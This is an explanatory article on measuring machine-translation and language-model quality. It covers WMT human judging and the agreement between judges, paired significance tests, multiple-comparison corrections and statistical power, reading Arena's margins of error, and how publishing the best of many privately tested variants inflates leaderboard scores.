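Metrics do better at comparing whole systems, because errors on individual texts partly cancel out. *Hy-MT3* reproduces WMT26 figures for how closely metrics matched human comparisons of systems, where 1 is a perfect match. An AI judge based on Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924. A large version of XCOMET scored 0.822, below the much simpler character-matching metric chrF, which scored 0.890.

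### Judges who penalised the alphabet

Human judges also make scoring mistakes. WMT25 asked for Serbian in Cyrillic script, but some systems wrote in Latin script, which Serbian speakers also read. CUNI-SFT used Latin throughout, and UvA-MT used it for about 96% of its words. In some passages, judges marked every word as an error because of the script and did not look for real mistakes. Their scores for these passages ranged from 10 to 90. They also left some nonexistent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as wrong.

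Using the wrong script is a failure to follow the instructions, so some penalty was reasonable. The problem was that its size depended on the judge. Using the wrong script is also a different kind of fault from a mistranslation, since software can convert one script to the other with few errors.

A researcher re-marked 40 Serbian documents in response to these problems. The re-marking covered nine translations, including the two that judges might have penalised too heavily. CUNI-SFT still came last, but UvA-MT did about as well as Claude 4 and ONLINE-B, although its official score was 76.2 and theirs were about 90.

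The researcher credited passages as especially idiomatic in every translation. These made up 5.7% of the words in the one by GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, compared with 4.2% in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini's. GemTrans also made many grammatical errors, so it did not overtake the leaders. But systems get little credit for good writing when judges mark only errors, and a buyer who wants lively prose may prefer a mid-ranked system.

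The re-marking is one person's opinion on a small sample, and the official ranking stayed as it was.

### How far the judges agreed

WMT25 gave all annotators for a language pair the same set of passages and measured the correlation between their scores. A correlation of 1 means their scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| From English into | Annotators | Agreement | Lowest and highest average score |
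|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 0.9 and 78.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 1.7 and 94.9 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 | 10.5 and 87.5 |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 0.64 | 79.8 and 90.3 |
| Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 67.8 and 89.2 |
| Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 70.5 and 88.4 |
| Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 0.5 and 9.8 |

High agreement can reflect a wide range in translation quality rather than more careful judging. If some translations are nearly worthless and others good, almost any two judges will give scores that correlate well. If all the translations are decent, small differences in taste matter more. This probably explains much of the gap in agreement between Arabic and Chinese, though not the fairly high agreement in Ukrainian. Judges can also agree because they share a strict standard. The three Arabic judges gave many systems scores close to zero, but a reader who is happy with Modern Standard Arabic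 might find some of those translations usable.

WMT25 could not measure agreement between annotators for English into Czech or Czech into German, because each language pair had only one annotator. Adding more passages or running a significance test would not show how much the scores reflect that person's taste.

Even trained people often give the same translation very different scores. In a test by Tencent's team, ten annotators who had majored in English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of about 15.6 points. An average over 400 passages varies much less, and its standard error would be about 0.8 points if the errors were independent.

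The team also reports that its AI judge varied by only 3.3 points over ten runs and calls this far more consistent than the human scores. This is unfair to the annotators because it compares ten different people with repeated runs of one judge, which can make the same mistake every time.

### What WMT changed in 2026

In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) announced in March that WMT would no longer use metrics to choose which systems people judged and would drop the preliminary automatic ranking. The rules allowed WMT to leave out broken systems and, if it received an extremely high number of entries, the weakest unconstrained systems.

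Judging every system equally would have been expensive, so WMT26 used dynamic sampling, which gives most of the judges' time to the leading systems. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. People first judge every system on a few passages. A program then randomly picks the next system to judge, favoring systems that currently rank higher. The system in first place is twice as likely to be picked as the one in second and 20 times as likely as the one in 20th.

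The researchers tested this by replaying 37 earlier WMT evaluations and measuring how well each method reproduced the full ranking. A score of 1 meant a perfect match, and mistakes near the top counted most. Dynamic sampling averaged 0.951 and equal sampling 0.924. However, dynamic sampling makes the order at the bottom less reliable, because a team there may be ranked on rather few judgments. The researchers also warn that judges may become stricter as they see more good translations.

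WMT26 also had judges compare several translations side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this on WMT25 translations from English into Japanese. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between two judges' scores from 20 to 17 points. But individual judges were no more consistent. When they scored the same translation twice, their two scores differed by an average of 10.5 points with three translations shown and 9.7 with one.

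A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was next to it. This matters little if the program mixes systems at random. With dynamic sampling, it could lower the leaders' scores by a fraction of a point, because they would appear next to other strong systems more often as the judging went on.

The same experiment shows how much a result can depend on the judges and the texts. In the official WMT25 ranking for Japanese, the human translation came first with 89.2, more than three points ahead of Gemini. The new study used other professional translators as judges and 97 passages that included no fiction. When these judges saw three translations at once, the human translation came third, behind Gemini and Algharb.

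### Organisers who enter their own contest

Organisers often enter their own systems at WMT, which may give them an advantage even if they do not intend it. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists 26 papers for the general translation task, and eight have an author who also co-wrote the organisers' findings. One is *North Small Translate*, which discloses in a footnote that its main author is an organiser. Another is UvA-MT's paper, whose authors include Christof Monz.

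Banning organisers from entering would remove this conflict of interest, but it could hurt work on small languages. Samuel Frontull and Jean Maillard helped organise WMT26 and also worked on two entries, one of them for Ligurian and Ladin, minority languages of Italy. Few other people may be able to build or test systems for these languages.

DISRPT 2023, a shared evaluation of software that analyses how the parts of a text relate to each other, used a milder remedy. It marked organisers' entries with an asterisk and had outsiders re-run systems to check the results. The asterisk lets readers see the conflict of interest without searching through author lists. A re-run can confirm that a system produces the reported output, but not that its developers had no early knowledge of the test. Organisers who enter therefore also need to finalise their system before they see the test material, or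 let colleagues who are not competing choose it.

Outsiders can re-run a system only if they have a copy of it. They can re-run *North Small Translate* because Cohere has released its weights. They can also re-run the entries in WMT26's model compression task because teams had to submit working systems. These include one whose sole author was Thamme Gowda, who was also the lead author of the task's findings. For a closed commercial model, outsiders can only send the same texts to the provider and hope that the model has not changed.

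## Testing whether one system beats another

A small gap between two systems' scores may be due to chance, and a different sample of questions might have reversed their order. This is easier to judge when both systems answered the same questions, because an analyst can compare them on each question as well as on average.

### Comparing systems item by item

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. A gets 82% right and B gets 80%, as follows.

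| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 760 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 140 |

An analyst who overlooked the pairing would treat the two scores as if they came from separate samples and add their variances. The standard error of the difference would then be 1.75 percentage points, making the two-point gap only 1.1 standard errors (z = 1.1). Two equally good systems would show a gap that large about one time in four.

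But A and B faced the same questions. If the sample happened to be easy, it was easy for both, and this shared luck drops out when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. The general formula is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far the two systems succeed and fail together. For a single question, the variances are 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148 and 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.160. The covariance is the share of questions that both got right minus the share expected if their results were unrelated, or 0.76 − 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.104. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.100 instead of 0.308. Over 1,000 questions, that makes the standard error 1.0 point and z = 2.0, and equally good systems would show such a gap less than 5% of the time. With separate samples, each system would need about 3,100 questions for the same precision.

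A reader who sees only the two percentages cannot repeat this calculation. If B never succeeded where A failed, A and B would differ on only 20 questions and z would be 4.5. If they differed on as many questions as their scores allow, z would be 1.0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore suggests that people who compare several models publish the difference for each pair, its standard error and the correlation between the scores. WMT publishes all its human judgments, so outsiders can run their own tests.

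### Which test fits which scores

A significance test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were equally good. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

McNemar's test suits items that are simply right or wrong. It leaves out the 900 questions on which A and B had the same result, since these give no evidence about which is better. If the systems were equally good, each of the other 100 questions would be like a coin toss. The test therefore compares the 60 that only A got right with the 40 that only B got right:

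z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0.

This gives p = 0.046. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives 0.057, which is above the 0.05 threshold. Both methods are acceptable, and the two values are almost equally strong evidence, so it would be a mistake to announce a winner in one case and a tie in the other.

The bootstrap works for almost any score, including scores that can only be computed over a whole test set. A computer draws 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It scores both systems on the same draw, which keeps the benefit of pairing, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the score differences give a margin of error, which in the example would run from about 0 to 4 points. The organiser of the 2023 ALTA contest, who posts as dmollaaliod (2023), used both McNemar's test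 and the bootstrap to confirm that the winning team's lead over the runner-up was significant.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test suits items with numerical scores, such as the marks from 0 to 100 that WMT's judges give. The analyst subtracts system B's score from system A's on each item, drops the ties, and ranks the remaining differences by size, ignoring their direction. The analyst then adds up the ranks separately for the items where A scored higher and those where B did. If the systems are equally good, the two sums should be similar. Because the test uses ranks instead of the actual differences, a judge who types 0 instead of 100 has only a limited effect on the result. However, the test does not compare average scores, which are what the leaderboard shows.

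### Items from the same document

In their basic form, these tests assume that the items are independent. Passages from the same document often are not, because a system that misunderstands who is speaking in a story may make the same mistake on every page.

The effect can be large. If each document has m questions, and two systems' score differences have correlation r within a document, the variance of the average difference grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If the 1,000 questions came from 100 documents with ten questions each, and r was 0.2, the variance would be 2.8 times as large and z would fall from 2.0 to 1.2.

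An analyst can correct for this by resampling whole documents, with all their items, in the bootstrap, or by using Miller's formulas for grouped items. The same applies to several versions of one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses paraphrases of each question and resamples whole questions for this reason. It also cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. With that correction, a reported z of 2.0 would be between 0.8 and 1.2.

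Repeated answers cause a similar problem. If a model answers each of 200 questions five times, the analyst has 1,000 answers, but the sample is still 200 questions. Averaging the five scores for each question reduces only the effect of randomness in the model's output.

WMT25's English source texts for news, fiction, speech and social media contain 332 passages from 87 documents. The speech documents have one passage each, but all 85 fiction passages come from two documents, so resampling documents is little help for fiction.

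### Rank ranges and clusters

Kocmi and colleagues use the Wilcoxon test on pairs of systems, with a threshold of 0.05, to work out which places each system could hold. The procedure has four steps:

1. They sort the systems by average human score.
2. From each system's row, they go up the table until they reach a system that differs significantly from it. The system's range starts one row below that.
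3. They go down the table in the same way, and the range ends one row above the first significant difference.
4. They divide the table into clusters wherever no range extends across the line between two rows.

These are the first 11 of the 19 rows for translation from English into Chinese.

| Row | System | Score | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algharb | 88.4 | 1 |
| 2 | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 88.2 | 2–4 |
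| 3 | Claude 4 | 86.9 | 2–5 |
| 4 | Wenyiil | 86.3 | 2–5 |
| 5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 85.0 | 3–6 |
| 6 | GemTrans | 84.4 | 5–10 |
| 7 | Qwen3-235B | 84.0 | 6–11 |
| 8 | GPT-4.1 | 84.0 | 5–10 |
| 9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8 | 6–11 |
| 10 | UvA-MT | 83.4 | 5–10 |
| 11 | Human translation | 82.1 | 11–13 |

For example, Claude 4, in row 3, does not differ significantly from Shy-hunyuan-MT just above it but does differ significantly from Algharb, so its range starts at 2. Among the systems below it, Claude does not differ significantly from Wenyiil or DeepSeek-V3 but does from GemTrans, so its range ends at 5.

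The procedure stops at the first significant difference, which can make a range too narrow. The human translation differs significantly from UvA-MT in the row above, so its range starts at 11. But it does not differ significantly from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen3-235B, which rank even higher. The range of 11 to 13 alone therefore makes the evidence against the human translation look stronger than it is.

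Clusters can also mislead in the opposite way, because two systems in the same cluster did not necessarily tie. Algharb is alone in the top cluster, and Laniqo, with 70.5, is alone in the bottom one. The 17 entries between them form a single cluster because their ranges overlap in an unbroken chain. Shy-hunyuan-MT is therefore in the same cluster as RuZh, which scored 75.7 and has a range of 17 to 18.

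n2c2, a series of contests in processing clinical text, shows its results in coloured bands of teams that do not differ significantly, and puts each team in the highest band possible. This is easier to read than a column of ranges. But a team that would fit in two bands appears only in the better one, so its position looks more certain than it is.

### Why a gap of 0.2 points was significant and one of 1.9 was not

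In the Chinese table, Algharb is significantly better than Shy-hunyuan-MT with a lead of 0.2 points, while Shy-hunyuan-MT's 1.9-point lead over Wenyiil is not significant. This can happen because the table sorts systems by average score, while the Wilcoxon test uses ranked differences on individual passages.

In an invented example, judges score systems A and B on the same 12 passages. A beats B on 11 of them, by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 points, and loses the last by 62 points. A's average is only 0.3 points higher. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the 12 differences from smallest to largest, then adds up the ranks for each system. The totals are 66 for A and 12 for B, which gives p = 0.03, so the difference is statistically significant.

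Against C, A wins seven passages by 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22 and 24 points and loses five by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. A's average is 3 points higher than C's, but the rank sums are 48 and 30 and p is about 0.5. The larger gap is much weaker evidence because A loses five of the twelve passages, by margins similar to those of its wins.

The Wilcoxon test can favour one system when the other has the higher average. If A had lost its worst passage to B by 70 points instead of 62, B would have the higher average, but the test would still favour A with the same p-value. Both results are valid, and the choice depends on whether a reader wants the better translation of most passages, which favours A, or can't risk a very bad one, which favours B.

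The WMT25 scores by domain fit this explanation. Algharb scored higher than Shy-hunyuan-MT by 1.8 points on both fiction and speech and by 3.2 on news, but lower by 4.0 on social media. Algharb probably did slightly better on most passages and lost much of that advantage on a smaller number.

The Maasai table has a more extreme case. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B both averaged 3.0, yet they differ significantly. Llama's score came mostly from social media, where it averaged 8.1. It scored between 0.1 and 2.1 in the other three domains, and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in all of them. DeepSeek-V3 did not differ significantly from AyaExpanse-8B, even though AyaExpanse-8B averaged 6.0.

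In the English-to-Italian ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GemTrans each scored 79.4, GPT-4.1 scored 79.0 and Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 78.7. No two of them differ significantly, so they share places 1 to 4. All four are significantly better than CommandA-WMT, which came fifth with 75.5. GPT-4.1 was about 13 points ahead of Gemini on fiction and about 12 behind on news, so the lead changed between them, much as it does between A and C in the example. The 0.7-point spread among these four is over three times the gap that gave Algharb sole first place in Chinese.

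### Making 171 comparisons

The Chinese table has 19 entries, which make 171 pairs. If all 19 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about nine significant differences on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 90%. WMT25's 16 human rankings contain roughly 2,800 pairs in total. Many of the systems really do differ, so the number of false differences is smaller than 5% of the pairs, but it is unlikely to be zero.

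*evalci* (2026) describes a software library that offers two standard corrections. Holm's method limits the chance of reporting even one false difference. With 171 pairs, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/171, or about 0.0003, the next below 0.05/170, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient, allowing some false differences but designed to keep them to 5% of those reported, on average. Under this method, the earlier p-value of 0.046 would count as significant only if more than 150 of the 171 pairs had p-values at least that small.

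The library applies the correction to all pairs, including those the user does not plan to report. That matters because people tend to notice the most striking pair and then test it. A team that names a single comparison before seeing any results does not need a correction.

Kocmi and colleagues don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons in describing the WMT25 rankings, so some of the rank ranges are probably too narrow. With a correction, Algharb might share first place with Shy-hunyuan-MT, depending on the exact p-value for their comparison, which anyone can calculate from the published judgments. A correction would also produce more ties, including some between systems that really differ in quality.

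### Tests too small to find a difference

The power of a statistical test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power. The number of questions needed to reach it depends on how often the two systems get different results. The table assumes that system A is right 82% of the time and that the systems differ on 10% of the questions.

| True gap | Questions needed, same for both systems | Questions needed per system, separate samples |
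|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 24,000 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 points | 300 | 1,000 |

With 1,000 shared questions, a test would find a true two-point gap only about half the time. With 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the gap has to be about four points for a test to find it 80% of the time. *evalci* cites a 2020 study by Card and colleagues that found standard-sized language-processing test sets too small for many of the differences that papers report as significant.

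Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. Suppose one system's true lead over another is one point, and the test has 1,000 shared questions. An observed lead must be about two points or more to be significant, and the better system gets a lead that large about 17% of the time. When it does, its observed lead is at least about double its true lead.

The dynamic sampling that WMT adopted for 2026 increases statistical power for comparing systems at the top of the table, where readers care most, but reduces it at the bottom. Two weak systems might also have few judged passages in common, which would leave little data for a paired test.

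### Rankings that depend on the method

A significance test takes the choice of metric, items and weights for granted. An organiser who had chosen differently might have published another winner.

Biomedical image analysis contests test software on tasks such as outlining tumours in scans. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning about their results in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*. A later guide, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, summarises evidence that rankings are highly sensitive to the data set, the way organisers combine metrics and the ranking method, so a winner may have come first by chance.

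The winner can depend on whether an organiser averages each system's scores and then ranks the averages, or ranks the systems on each case and then averages the ranks. In the invented example where A loses one passage by 70 points, B wins by the first method and A by the second. Using several metrics does not necessarily help. The guide cites an analysis of 138 biomedical contests, three of which had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric and so counted it twice.

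Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021) noted in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* that researchers had paid almost no attention to uncertainty in contest results, and they released software for examining it. Several of them, including Lena Maier-Hein, also worked on the 2018 paper.

WMT25 publishes scores by domain, so readers can try other weights. In the Chinese ranking, a different system leads each of the four domains: GPT-4.1 for fiction, Algharb for news, Shy-hunyuan-MT for social media and Gemini 2.5 Pro for speech. The next table shows where five systems would have ranked if WMT had left out one domain and given the other three equal weight.

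| System | Official order by score | Without fiction | Without social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algharb | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 4 | 9 |

Algharb stays first in both cases, which supports its win better than the 0.2-point lead does. The middle of the table is much less stable. Gemini would rise five places if one amateur story were removed, so its official rank depends heavily on how the judges rated its translation of that story.

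The number of translations judges see at once also affects the ranking. In Zouhar and colleagues' Japanese experiment for *Contrastive ESA*, the human translation came third when judges saw three translations at once but fifth of ten when they saw one at a time. Algharb overtook Gemini when judges saw two at once.

They also checked how much the ranking depended on particular items by repeatedly drawing random subsets of between 10% and 90% of the judgments and comparing each subset's ranking with the full one. The average correlation was about 0.80, which means that roughly one pair of systems in ten was in the wrong order. In a smaller trial with only four translations, the correlation was 0.96. It was lower with ten systems because more pairs were close enough to swap places.

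Random subsets show what usually happens when some data are missing. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examines the worst case for arenas by looking for a small fraction of votes, such as 1%, whose removal would change the order of the Bradley–Terry scores. It reports that removing a handful of votes can be enough to change the order at the top.

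This result follows from how close the leading systems are. In Arena's ranking of early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was two points ahead of the next system. By a rough calculation, removing about 160 of its wins, out of more than 27,000 votes in its battles, would erase that lead. Random loss of data would almost never remove only wins, so the result does not mean the scores are likely to be far wrong.

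### Reading Arena's margins of error

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by a Chinese technology news site, gives each system's score with a margin of error. The next table shows five of the top ten systems from the September edition. The last two columns are calculated from the scores and margins, assuming that these are the usual 95% margins and that errors in different scores are unrelated.

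| System | Score | Votes | Leader's advantage | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 | 2 ± 6.4 | 50.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 | 3 ± 12.1 | 50.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 1494 ± 9 | 5,125 | 13 ± 10.3 | 51.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 ± 5 | 24,064 | 15 ± 7.1 | 52.2% |

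The margin for the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For the top two systems that is √(25 + 16) = 6.4, more than three times their two-point gap, so Claude Opus 4.6 could easily be the stronger system. This margin is approximate because Arena estimates all the scores together, which makes their errors related.

Many people instead check whether the two intervals overlap, which is too strict. Claude Fable 5's interval runs from 1502 to 1512 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 1485 to 1503, so they overlap slightly. But the difference is 13 ± 10.3, which excludes zero, so it is significant. When errors are unrelated, intervals that do not touch always mean a significant difference, and if one system's score lies inside the other's interval, the difference is not significant. If the intervals overlap but neither contains the other system's score, the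 interval for the difference has to be calculated.

These shortcuts do not work for systems that answered the same questions. In the example with 1,000 questions, A's interval is 82 ± 2.4 and B's is 80 ± 2.5. B's score lies inside A's interval, yet the paired test gives z = 2.0. Each interval includes the luck of which questions were chosen, but the part of that luck that affects both systems equally cancels out in the paired test.

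A new system's rank needs particular caution because it is based on few votes. In early August, IT之家 reported that Qwen 3.8 Max had entered Arena's overall ranking in fifth place with 1496 points. Five weeks later it was 22nd, with 1480. Changes in opponents or prompts may explain some of the fall, but a newcomer near the top is also more likely than not to have been lucky with its first votes.

The leaders have since changed, but the scores are just as close. In late November, according to IT之家, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1520. A seven-point lead gives Carbon an expected win rate of 51% against Argon. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth.

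### Differences that matter

Even a two-point lead would be statistically significant with enough votes, about ten times as many as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had in September. The leader would still be expected to win only 503 of every 1,000 votes. Price would be a better basis for choosing between the two, since Claude Fable 5 cost twice as much.

A small test may miss a large gap, so the absence of a significant difference does not by itself show that two systems are equivalent. A reader can instead decide in advance how large a difference would affect the choice, then check whether the whole margin of error falls within that limit. The top two systems in September differed by 2 ± 6.4 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate between 49.4% and 51.2%. A reader who would ignore anything within two percentage points of an even split can conclude that the systems are equivalent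 for that purpose. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses formal tests of this kind, with the limits fixed beforehand.

In Arena's separate September ranking for web front-end development, GPT-6 Astra had 1797 ± 24 points and Claude Fable 5.1 had 1762 ± 16. The lead of 35 ± 29 points is statistically significant and implies a win rate of 55%, but the true rate could be from just under 51% to about 59%. GPT-6 Astra is probably better at this work, but its advantage may be too small to notice.

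Algharb's statistically significant lead over Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 would make little difference to anyone who needs Chinese translations. Both systems average just above 88. On the scale Zouhar and colleagues proposed in 2026, judges score in steps of five points, and a translation that scores from 85 to 100 needs little or no proofreading. Shy-hunyuan-MT leads GPT-4.1 by about 8 points on news and social media combined, which would matter more to a publisher of such texts, although the official ranking does not test those two domains separately.

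## Testing private versions and publishing the best

Only a few points separate Arena's leading systems, so a company gains a good deal if it can choose which of its scores to publish. Companies can do this on Arena by testing systems under code names, which also keep voters from recognising a brand.

A company that is about to release a language model usually has several finished candidates, trained on slightly different data or with different settings. It can send them all to Arena, which gives each its own code name and enters it in ordinary battles. As in any other battle, visitors vote without knowing who made the candidates. Arena privately tells the company how each candidate scored. The company then releases one, and only that one appears on the leaderboard, under its official name. Readers cannot tell whether its score was the company's only attempt or the best of 27.

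Arena's rules allow a company to test 27 versions. ImageNet limited testing, and its organisers asked Baidu's team not to take part for a year because it had exceeded the limit.

### Private tests in early 2025

Most of the public evidence on how companies used this option comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Singh and colleagues released in April 2025. They combined several datasets covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. Arena leaves private battles out of the data it publishes, so the researchers collected their own sample from the website between January and March 2025. They asked each code-named model who had made it and attributed the model to a company if it kept giving that company's name. Some attributions may be wrong because models can misidentify their makers. The researchers published their list of code names and invited companies to correct it.

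Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main Arena in the weeks before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Reka, a smaller company, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta's count may be unusually high because the sample happened to cover the weeks before a launch. In the abstract of the later conference version, Singh and colleagues attribute the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

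By November 2024, companies were probably already testing private versions and publishing the best. On 14 November, an experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on Arena. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another experimental Gemini took first place a day later. Singh and colleagues argue that a company is unlikely to take the lead twice in a week unless it is testing several versions at once.

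The study began after researchers at Cohere, which competes on Arena, noticed that their Aya Expanse model was appearing in few battles and asked Arena why. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Cohere led the research and may lose more than others from rules that favour large US companies. Cohere's interest is a good reason to check the study's conclusions, but Arena's organisers did not dispute the count of 27 in their reply. The Decoder also reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, had become "a bit suspicious" of the leaderboard.

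LMArena, as Arena was then called, disputed the charge of favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that large laboratories submit more because they develop more models. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues count four Cohere variants on the main Arena, all submitted as experiments for their study, and say that Cohere had never tested privately before.

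The organisers also reject the phrase "unstated policy", because their rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. But in the same reply they promise to state explicitly in future that every provider may test several variants. That suggests the earlier rules were unclear on this point, and a small laboratory could easily have assumed it was allowed only one.

### What choosing among scores is worth

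To measure the benefit of extra tries, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena in March 2025 without revealing that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the two margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. Each score has a margin of about 21 points, which makes the difference 17 ± 30 points. Two identical models with such margins would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that keeps the higher of two scores benefits from this noise, so LMArena's reply does not count against the experiment.

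The best-of-k values for repeated tries on a test set also apply here. With 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, a system's score has a standard error of about 10 points, judging by the margins in Arena's September 2026 ranking. The table shows how far above its true level the highest-scoring of several identical models would score on average.

| Identical versions tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
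|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 3 | 8 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 9 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 12 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 13 points |

A company that tested 27 identical models and published the best score would therefore gain about 20 points from luck alone. Users would hardly notice the difference, because a system that leads by 20 points wins only 53% of votes. The difference matters more for leaderboard rank. In September, the leader, Claude Fable 5, was 15 points ahead of Muse Spark 1.1, which was also in the top ten.

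LMArena estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 13 points in the table, so the estimate seems to include only the gain from luck among equally good versions.

When the versions differ in quality, luck accounts for only part of the gain from publishing the best one. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The top-scoring version would then score about 28 points above the average, and about half of that lead would be real. With fresh votes, its score would probably fall by about 14 points. LMArena is therefore right that private testing helps companies find their best model.

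Singh and colleagues also tested two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both been candidates for release. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, and nine models ranked between them. The 38-point difference is slightly larger than its margin of error, about 34, so these versions probably did differ in quality.

The best-known figure in *The Leaderboard Illusion* comes from a simulation and is the weakest part of the study. The researchers drew scores for imaginary model variants from a bell curve centred on 1200 and recorded the highest. LMArena objects that the result depends on the width of the curve, which the researchers chose. The May 2025 revision also still gives two conflicting estimates of how much choosing the best variant raises the score. A summary box gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20.

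A gain of 100 points from 10 variants and a gain of 50 from 20 cannot come from the same curve, since more variants should bring a larger gain. The first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. Two variants would then differ by an average of 73 points in the first case and 30 in the second. The two Aya-Vision-32B versions differed by 38 points, which fits the second case better, although a single pair is weak evidence. Singh and colleagues give no figure in points in their conference slides, and the 100 should not be treated as a measurement.

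### Prompts as training data

Testing more variants also gives a company more data, because it receives every prompt that Arena sends to the models it runs. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 22% for xAI, about 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's 19.2%. These shares partly overlap because both models in a battle receive the same prompt. LMArena says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest laboratories often have several of the best.

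LMArena also accuses the researchers of undercounting open models. It says they put the share at 8.8%, while its own statistics from April 2025 put it at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides counted different things. In the revised paper, 41 fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and another 83 models that anyone can download, such as Llama, received 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure.

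Last month's prompts are useful for training because some prompts recur. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere had received from Arena. On average, about a fifth of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment to find out how much training on Arena data could help a model. Researchers trained one of Cohere's small models in three ways that differed only in how much of the training material came from Arena. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

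| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues report that the win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly, so the training made the model better at prompts like Arena's but not at everything.

LMArena objects that the experiment does not support a claim about Arena scores, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation describes models in general and may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, which might learn to write answers that the judge, GPT-4o, scores higher than people would. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps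 with Arena prompts, but it does not show how many points a company would gain on the leaderboard or that any company trained its models this way.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score came from Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta's announcement called this version experimental, but it was not the one people could download. Arena's organisers said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. They also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it entered in 32nd place.

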